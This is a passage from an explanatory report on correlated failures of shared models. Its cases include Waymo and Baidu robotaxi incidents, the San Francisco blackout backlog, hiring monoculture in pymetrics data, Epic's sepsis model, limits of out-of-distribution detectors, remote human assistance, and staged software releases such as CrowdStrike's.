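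*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates those three entries to 9 November, citing the recall documents. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November, citing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Either three cars made the same mistake together twice in a week, or the sources give different dates for one event.

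This was Waymo's third attempt to correct the problem in seven months. The seven entries in May came after the operational changes in April, those in October came after the June software, and the last three came after the update on 6 November. Each correction may still have helped. The autumn filing lists eight incidents in 37 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring, and the fleet had grown. Without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars had become better at handling closures.

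On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the agency pointed to earlier restrictions and corrections after the May incidents, which had failed to prevent new ones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. By 30 November it had no final repair, and its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

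Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description fits one car's attempt in early November to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic. It fits less well for the several cars that entered closed lanes on the same day, and for the problem that returned after a fleet-wide repair.

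The second November recall also covered all 4,488 cars, which might not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers notes that Waymo had corrected this fault through software before it filed the recall.

### Thousands of correct crossings and a traffic jam

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's fleet contributed to the city's traffic jams. This happened even though the cars correctly treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

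The cause was a fallback, an action a unit takes when it is unsure, such as stopping or asking a person. At some dark traffic signals, a Waymo car asks a remote worker to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, many cars sent requests at once, which created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

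A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. If, for example, cars send 60 requests a minute and the staff can answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour it holds 600 requests, and a new one waits 15 minutes for an answer. By then, the waiting cars may be blocking cars whose requests the staff have already answered.

This joint failure was unusual because few cars, if any, needed to misread the scene for the system to fail. A single Waymo car at a single dark traffic light would probably have requested help from staff, received an answer and driven on. But the cars shared the same level of caution, and the blackout led many of them to request help at once. A model with justified uncertainty can therefore still contribute to a joint failure if every copy is uncertain at the same time and all of them depend on the same staff.

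Waymo's account leaves out how many requests the cars sent, how long staff took to respond and how many cars stopped in traffic. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered several possible explanations. The power cut might have disrupted mobile networks, leaving the cars unable to get help. The cars might have rejected the advice they received. Or the company might have managed its queue badly, for instance by answering requests in an order that left some robotaxis trapped behind others. Waymo later mentioned a backlog, which supports the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

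Smith also objects to treating every stop as safe. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this state, so that merely pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, doesn't qualify. The argument is stronger for a fleet, because a hundred stopped cars can keep fire engines out of a district, while other drivers can go around a single one.

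Waymo eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark signals with less hesitation. This change should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks when a wrong decision can cause a collision. Waymo gives no figures for how often those checks had caught a mistake.

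California's rules now address such emergencies more directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes zones that driverless cars may not enter during a public safety incident and that cars already inside must leave. An early order could keep a fleet from adding to a traffic jam, but an order to leave may have little effect once the streets are full, because the cars cannot get out.

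### The stoppage in Wuhan

The 100 or more Baidu robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 also stranded passengers in traffic, apparently for a different reason. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

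Police attributed the Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan to a "system failure", which could mean a server breakdown, a lost connection, a faulty update or an error in the driving software itself. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. The timing still points to infrastructure, because a learned error would need something like a blackout or a snowstorm to confuse so many cars at once, and police did not blame any such event.

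How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If a server failed in Wuhan, a second company with its own servers would probably have kept running, even if it had bought the same driving model from Baidu. A different model would not have helped if both companies rented the same servers. In San Francisco, a second company might have escaped the jam by asking for confirmation less often or having more staff available per car. Of these incidents, a different driving model might by itself have prevented only Waymo's construction-zone entries, and only if it recognised the closures that Waymo's cars missed.

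### Crash rates against human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter. If these figures are even roughly right, replacing the cars with human drivers because of the recalls would probably injure more people.

The evidence has also grown quickly. Waymo's cars had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, more than 100 million by December 2025, and over 200 million by the time of its 2026 account of lessons from that driving.

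The figures come from the company, and such comparisons depend heavily on which human drivers are chosen. Waymo's 2024 recall statement says that its research compared its crash rates with those of people in the cities where it operates. This is fairer than using a national average, which would include drunk drivers on rural roads that no Waymo car uses. But a city average can still mislead if the cars avoid storms, difficult junctions or fast roads. People also often leave minor crashes unreported, while a company with cameras on every car can record them all, which would make Waymo look worse than it is. Serious crashes are harder to leave unreported, but they are rarer, so estimating their rate requires many more miles of driving.

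Smith praises Waymo's academic work but wants much fuller accounts of individual incidents, including what the company doesn't yet know and when it has made each promised change. The construction-zone record supports that request, because someone who read only the crash figures would have had no reason to expect three failed corrections in one year.

Even perfect crash figures would measure only the average failure rate. In the example above, the fleet has five serious crashes where human drivers would have 100. A shared flaw that caused another 95 on a single evening would cancel the fleet's advantage for the whole period. Nothing in Waymo's recall record comes close to this. The towed-truck incident caused minor damage, and Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus or autumn closed-lane events. Human drivers also have bad days, such as the first icy morning of winter, so a full comparison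 would include the worst days of both.

By the 3/n rule, 1,000 days without a mass crash would still be consistent with about one a year, and that upper limit holds only if the software and the conditions stayed the same. Waymo has changed both. It added freeway driving only in 2025 (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) and has since suspended it twice. Its record at freeway speeds, where a joint failure could kill the most people, is therefore much shorter than the total of 200 million miles suggests.

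## Field studies of shared models in hospitals and hiring

A flaw shared by robotaxis can make many cars fail on one evening. If hospitals or employers share a flawed model that makes decisions about people, one person can also get the same wrong answer from all of them. This is harder to notice because each employer knows only about its own rejection, and the rejections may come months apart.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, illustrate correlated failure with three companies and ten great candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each company rejects a different pair, with no overlap, every candidate gets at least two offers.

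### A measure of universal failure

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, similar to the observed-to-expected ratio for separately written programs. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. In the example, the expected share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three companies reject the same two candidates, the observed share is 20% and the measure is 25. If they reject pairs with no candidate in common, the measure is 0.

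The measure is designed to separate shared failure from overall accuracy, so a high value doesn't mean that many people are affected. For k identical systems with failure rate p, it equals p/p^k, or 1/p^(k−1). Three identical systems score 10,000 if each fails 1% of people, but only 4 if each fails half. Deciding whether a market needs attention therefore requires the observed share of people whom all the systems fail, as well as the ratio.

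In the 2022 experiments, which used this measure, sharing training data made outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects. The effect of shared data was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so checking only group averages could miss much of it.

### An audit of commercial systems

Toups and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial products sold between 2020 and 2022. An earlier audit had run systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others on eleven standard datasets, with three systems for each kind of task. The table covers four of these datasets, with expected shares and ratios calculated from the published error rates.

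| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Written reviews (YELP) | 4%, 11%, 49% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| Spoken commands (AMNIST) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

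On all eleven datasets, the systems all failed together more often than chance would predict. The rate of these shared failures was often about half the best system's own failure rate. A user whom the best product failed could therefore try both rivals and still have only about an even chance of finding one that worked.

Improvements to one system rarely helped the people whom all the systems had failed. When Amazon's system for judging the tone of a text improved on one dataset, it corrected 303 more answers than before, but none were cases that both rivals had also got wrong. Across all the improvements in the audit, the other two systems had also failed on 27% of the cases that the improving system could have corrected, but on only 10% of those it did correct. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since cases that three systems get wrong are probably harder than cases that only one gets wrong.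 Some cases may also have had wrong labels, which no improvement could fix. Toups and colleagues easily labelled examples of facial expressions that all three systems had misread, but they acknowledge that researchers dispute whether anyone can read emotions from faces.

These systems are now old, and the tests did not involve real customers. Toups said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the team didn't know where the products were used or who used them, so it could not trace the effects on anyone's life.

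The same paper compared three skin-disease models with two dermatologists on 656 images. The dermatologists' results were more alike than the models', so human experts do not necessarily fail independently. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than expected by chance on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference. Two doctors provide little evidence about dermatologists in general, but the models' results suggest that a second opinion from another model may be less useful to a patient with dark skin.

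### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, supplied them with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before outsiders published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of these cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of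 the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

The Michigan test doesn't establish that the model did equally badly at other hospitals. A later study of nine hospitals in one network found that the same model's performance varied between them, as expected when patients differ. The Michigan result still gave every other user a reason to check. A hospital that relied on the supplier's figures would have had no warning of poor performance.

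COVID-19 then changed the mix of patients in hospitals everywhere within a few weeks. Another study by Wong and colleagues, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), compared the three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had postponed other care, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of these alerts were probably justified, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the extra alerts reached nurses and doctors in all the hospitals when they had the least time to answer them, much as the San Francisco blackout caused many robotaxis to send requests to the same remote staff at once. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts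 off in April 2020.

Epic later released a version that hospitals can train on their own records. This reduces weight sharing, though the hospitals still share a design and a list of inputs.

Locally trained models can still have the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in models for eye disease. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 trained medical models in which equally valid models gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. A patient can therefore get a different answer at another hospital if it uses a different model, but if all hospitals install the same one, the developer's arbitrary choice affects the patient at every hospital. Larger models that were also more accurate disagreed less, which improves consistency but leaves a patient whom they all misjudge with fewer chances of a correct second opinion.

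### 156 employers and one vendor

The most direct field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as attention to risk, planning and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to look at those any further.

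Most employers did not run the same model. Only 42 models served more than one employer, and few people applied to two employers that shared one. The employers mostly shared a vendor, a training method and the applicant's game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result could be used in every application pymetrics screened for the next eleven months.

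Of the 35,712 people who made exactly four applications, 10% received no recommendation. If each application had independently had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, built from the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than this baseline predicted. The headline figure is that 4% of people with ten applications were rejected all ten times, but only 522 people applied that often, so this is about 21 people and much less certain than the result for four applications.

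The researchers also tested how applicants would fare at jobs they had never applied for, which ordinary labour-market data cannot show. They had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. All 939 people with complete results were recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply to only a few jobs. When the researchers drew jobs at random from those that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from every job below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

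To test whether the same people would have been rejected everywhere without a shared vendor, the researchers compared their data with an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, universal rejection was close to the independent baseline, and the differences across all numbers of applications were small enough to be chance. For example, 3.2% of invented applicants with ten applications got no reply from any company, against an expected 6.4%.

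This comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally attractive to employers, apart from traits such as race, sex and age. Real applicants also differ in ability, and those differences alone would make some people fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately. The comparison shows that universal rejection is not always more common than chance would predict, but it can't separate the vendor's effect from that of real differences between applicants.

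The study's finding on race doesn't depend on that question. US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as a warning sign if the gap is statistically significant. Across all the vendor's applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But 10.6% of individual positions failed the test for Black applicants, which the overall ratio doesn't show. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants who reported their race.

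### Whether different models give people a second chance

If employers move from specialised screening tools to general language models, their choices may become more or less alike. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, using four wordings of the instructions. They found that the models were similar but rarely all turned down the same person. Even a single model's results varied somewhat with the wording.

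This result is more reassuring than the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found on benchmarks, but the two are compatible. With 50 models, one acceptance prevents universal rejection, even if the other 49 models all reject the applicant. Someone who applies to only five employers is more likely to be rejected by all of them, particularly if all five use the most popular model.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that having many equally good models available will by itself make outcomes more varied. Employers would have to choose different models, and nothing requires them to. Cohen and colleagues propose training a set of accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. That would also require someone to coordinate the training.

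### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Shared hiring algorithms can harm employers as well as applicants. In the paper that made algorithmic monoculture a research topic, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers can end up worse off even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In their main model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates and hires the highest-ranked one still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who judges independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

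Suppose there are three candidates, two good and one bad. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. The algorithm is better, ranking the bad candidate first 2% of the time, second 32% and last 66%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one firm gets the bad candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that candidate first or second. This happens 34% of the time.

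If both firms use recruiters, the first firm hires the bad candidate 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, a good and a bad candidate remain. The second recruiter, who ranks the candidates separately, puts the bad candidate above the remaining good one 25% of the time. This is the 10% of rankings with the bad candidate first, plus half of the 30% with the bad candidate second. The chance that one of the firms hires the bad candidate is therefore 10% + 90% × 25%, or 32.5%.

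The firms do slightly better when both use their recruiters, the less accurate method, because the second firm gets a separate assessment instead of choosing from what remains on the first firm's list. Yet neither firm has a reason to switch back to its recruiter alone, because doing so would raise its own risk of hiring the bad candidate from 17% to 17.25%.

The effect is small here and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss was about 4%. They also describe a standard model of ranking in which sharing makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If a shared algorithm is accurate enough, it also leads to better hires than separate evaluations do. The theorem shows that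 better accuracy for each firm need not mean better hiring overall, but it gives no reason to expect a large loss in practice.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can grow with the number of firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market in which many firms judge applicants independently. An applicant needs only one favourable judgement, so firms must set a high bar to avoid hiring too many people. If very large errors of judgement are rare enough, almost everyone who clears that bar is among the best applicants. With a shared algorithm, one misjudgement can keep an excellent applicant out of every firm, however many firms there are. But if large errors are common, independent judgement can do very badly, because the people who clear the bar are mostly those whom some firm has greatly overrated.

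In this model, applicants gain something when firms share an algorithm. Those who get a job are more likely to get the one they most wanted, because the firms all rate the same people highly and those people can choose between offers. People who can send many applications also have less of an advantage.

### Whether monoculture excludes more people

Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection that monoculture excludes more people by pointing to the fixed number of jobs. They also argue that a candidate turned down by one firm can still be hired by the next one that uses the same algorithm, because the runner-up is at the top of the list once the first firm has hired its favourite.

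If two firms each hire one of three candidates and nothing is known about their rankings, a given candidate has a one-in-three risk of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking. There are six possible shared rankings, and the candidate comes last in two of them. With separate rankings there are 36 combinations, and the candidate ends up without a job in 12.

Whether a single shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to exclude an entire group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one is sure to exclude a group, while a mixture may not. A shared algorithm can't exclude an entire group if none of the algorithms is that biased, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single ranking.

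They are right that a rejection by a screening model is different from unemployment, and the pymetrics data contain only rejections. But they count how many people lack a job at one time, and it also matters whether the same people lack one each time. Suppose 10% of applicants go without work every year. If chance decides who they are, a typical person is out of work one year in ten, whereas a fixed algorithm may keep the same people out of work for all ten years. The average is the same, but the fixed algorithm probably does more damage, because long unemployment uses up savings and makes employers less willing to interview someone.

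The argument doesn't apply to hospitals or to cars. In a hospital, when a model misses one patient's sepsis, no other patient gets the diagnosis instead.

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection stronger, that monoculture wastes information. If the shared algorithm is only as good as each of the alternatives, a market with several algorithms benefits from their different judgements and is more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates. Combining all the algorithms into one shared algorithm should work at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether competing firms could do this in practice.

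### When nobody knows the right answer

The sepsis study could count mistakes because doctors eventually found out which patients had sepsis, although early treatment may have prevented some predicted cases and made correct alerts look false. Hiring data are much less complete because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The pymetrics records can therefore show that many models rejected the same person, but not whether any of them was wrong.

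Suppose one applicant in twenty fails everywhere. The records would look the same whether those people were unsuited to all the jobs they sought or were able but played the games in an unusual way. Bommasani and colleagues say they have no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity.

A statistical adjustment can't fully separate shared blind spots from hard questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of language-model data that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues had used. When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and some became slightly negative. That might mean there was little monoculture to begin with. But they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot that all the models shared would also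 count as difficulty.

A second experiment showed how the choice of models to compare can hide real similarity. The researchers trained 57 models to predict people's incomes, including 40 of one type. When they analysed only those 40, the models appeared almost independent. The similarity became visible only after they added models of other types, which succeeded on some of the cases that the first type tended to get wrong. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

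Hiring records from a single vendor are therefore an especially poor place to look for that vendor's blind spots, because they don't separate an applicant's "difficulty" from the vendor's error. Better evidence would come from scoring the same applicants with an unrelated method, or from employers who interviewed or hired a random sample of the applicants the model rejected and recorded how they did. Either would need cooperation from companies that have little reason to offer it. The researchers' access to the pymetrics data ended on 31 December 2025.

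## Trials of safeguards against joint failure

An operator can limit the damage from a model's blind spots without finding them all. Each unit can carry a detector for unfamiliar inputs, or stop and request human help when its confidence is low. The operator can also release updates in stages or run several different models. Each of these safeguards prevents some failures, but units that share a model usually share its safeguards too, so a safeguard can fail in all of them at once.

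### How detectors work and how much they miss

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks, and the unit raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors treat an input as unfamiliar when the model's confidence in its classification is low. Others measure how far the input's *features*, the numbers a network computes just before its answer, lie from those of the training data.

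A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also raises more false alarms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two standard measures of this trade-off. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. AUROC covers all thresholds, and on it guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Epic's sepsis model scored 63% on this measure.

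*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 existing detectors with several versions of a new one. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the best AUROC was just under 89%, and the best detectors missed about 37% of unfamiliar images. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, they missed about half.

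Detectors also ranked differently from test to test. The detector ASH had the highest AUROC on ImageNet but the lowest on CIFAR-10, a simpler collection, where it failed to flag 82% of unfamiliar images. Results can be much worse outside image recognition. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, no detector's average AUROC exceeded 55%.

Suppose 1% of a car's inputs are unfamiliar and its detector performs as well as the best detectors do on ImageNet. Of 10,000 inputs, the 9,900 familiar ones cause 495 false alarms. The 100 unfamiliar ones cause 63 alarms, and the detector misses the other 37. Nearly nine in ten alarms are false, so a car that stopped for each one would hardly be usable. Making the detector less sensitive would make the car usable, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs.

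A detector this weak is more useful to a control centre than to a single car, because the centre can count alarms across the fleet. On a normal day, about 5 in every 100 inputs trigger an alarm. If a snowfall made every input unfamiliar, about 63 in every 100 would, and the centre would see the increase after a few hundred inputs. It could then tell every car to slow down or pull over, though this would be too late for cars that had already made a mistake.

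This works only if the detector can recognise that kind of shift. In the fleet of 1,000 units, a shifted day causes about 300 failures. If the detector prevented 63% of them every time, about 111 would remain. If it instead recognised 63% of the kinds of shift and missed the others completely, most shifted days would cause no failures, but a day with about 300 would still come about once every nine months. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so they can't be told apart by an average benchmark score.

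### Why a detector can share the model's blind spots

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors don't measure unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that no known label scores well above the others, which also happens with a blurred photograph of a familiar object. But a model trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

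Detectors based on features have a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and checked whether a common detector could use its features to recognise dogs as unfamiliar. The detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features.

Larger networks trained on ImageNet had the same problem in a milder form. Li, Lu and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do by training a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier couldn't clearly separate the two on the harder collections. Keeping only the most useful features raised an ordinary detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the features that worked best for one collection made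 the detector worse on others, so a developer would have to know which kind of unfamiliar images to expect.

The researchers conclude that the whole approach is flawed, and that using bigger models or groups of models doesn't fix it. That may be too harsh for an operator who only wants fewer failures, since a detector that catches 63% of unfamiliar images is still useful. But if the model's features don't capture a difference, a detector built on them will miss that difference in every copy.

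Detectors also have mathematical limits. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that detection is impossible to learn in several settings, though some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a detector that trains only on familiar inputs and must later separate them from an unknown kind. It proves that no amount of training data is enough in every case if the detector can assume only that the two kinds don't overlap. Any set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be either a familiar kind missing from the examples or something new.

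Unfamiliar inputs can be detected if they always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then safely accept anything within that distance of an example it has seen, and with enough examples it will accept nearly every familiar input. This assumption is reasonable for a snowstorm, which changes the whole image, but much less so for the towed pickup in Phoenix, because that scene looked like ordinary traffic except for the direction one vehicle faced.

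### Stopping or asking a person

An alarm helps only if the unit can respond safely, such as by stopping or asking a remote worker for help. If 500 vehicles together send 250 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, they create 125 minutes of work per hour. That would keep about two people busy, so a staff of ten looks like more than enough.

If shifted conditions bring 10,000 requests an hour, or one from each car every three minutes, answering them all would take 83 people. Ten people can answer 1,200 an hour, so the backlog would grow by 8,800 requests an hour.

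The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. The staff release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for about three minutes before it needs help again, so only about 60 cars can be moving at any time. Within a quarter of an hour, the other 440 are standing still, and the staff take more than 20 minutes to reach a new request. Doubling the staff would get only another 60 cars moving. The San Francisco blackout produced this kind of backlog.

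These staffing levels are realistic. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that they oversaw about 3,000 robotaxis. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 50 in the example. At 30 seconds a request, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, just under three per car. The real capacity may be lower, since the 70 include a team that handles emergencies.

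Nobody outside the companies can calculate how large an increase they could handle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven US companies it asked refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. It covers signal delay in more detail, giving averages of 150 milliseconds for Waymo's assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Such a delay could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but for an assistant who only gives advice, it is trivial compared with a 20-minute queue.

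A unit can avoid the queue if it can fall back safely without an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The truck must still recognise a safe place to stop, and a freeway may not have enough such places for every truck that needs one on the same evening. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews as well as lost communications.

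### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Even a person who answers in time may not correct the machine, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

Suppose a car's plan is wrong in 2% of difficult scenes. A person who judges each scene without seeing the plan might miss 10% of those errors, leaving 0.2% of scenes with an uncaught error. If seeing the plan first leads the person to accept half of the wrong plans, the share of scenes with an uncaught error rises to 1%. Both miss rates are hypothetical, but in this example seeing the plan first could undo nearly half of the benefit of human review.

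Remote assistance often works in the riskier order, with the vehicle proposing a choice before a person reviews it. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, the company's assistants suggest driving choices or approve those the vehicle proposes. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars likewise sent staff a choice to confirm.

A backlog makes careful checking harder. If ten people had to answer 10,000 requests an hour, each would have 3.6 seconds per request, which is probably enough time to press a button but not to study an unusual junction. The safeguard then fails either because cars block the streets while staff check properly, or because staff hurry and let more mistakes through.

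There is little direct evidence on how often people catch errors under such pressure. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their programs were secure. This supports the idea that people don't reliably compensate for a machine's mistakes, but writing a program is very different from clearing a queue of stopped cars.

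A National Transportation Safety Board investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice. One incident doesn't give an error rate, but it shows that the remote assistant and the car's own check can fail on the same decision.

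Giving the car a stronger veto would not fully solve this. A car may reject correct advice because of the same faulty perception that led it to ask for help, and every other car in that situation may do the same. But if cars always obey, one badly worded instruction to the staff could cause the same mistake in hundreds of cars.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can also cause a joint failure by installing a faulty update in every unit. In a *staged release*, the developer installs the update in a few units, watches them, and then moves on to larger groups. A *rollback* restores the previous version if something goes wrong.

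CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped these stages when it updated Falcon, its program that looks for signs of an attack on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent Windows computers a file of new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but the fault had affected 8.5 million devices and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reported.

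CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between two parts of the program, not to a learned model. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automated check had approved the rule because the check also assumed there would be 21 entries.

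CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it didn't do this for files of rules. A trial on a small group would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files too.

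Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others took much longer to recover. Ten days later, by CrowdStrike's count, the number of Windows computers in contact with its service was back to about 99% of the usual level. A rollback does little for a unit that can no longer start, and it cannot undo an accident the unit has already caused.

A staged release can also miss a fault that nothing triggers during the rollout. The version of Falcon that supplied only 20 entries had gone through a staged release in February. It ran for nearly five months, and four earlier sets of rules worked as expected, because none of them triggered the fault.

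Google had a similar failure in June 2025, even though it had released the faulty code region by region. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the failing code "was never exercised during this rollout", because only a certain policy change could trigger it. Each region appeared healthy until Google made that change two weeks later, which set off the fault across regions and caused the service to fail. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the staged release to laying land mines across regions.

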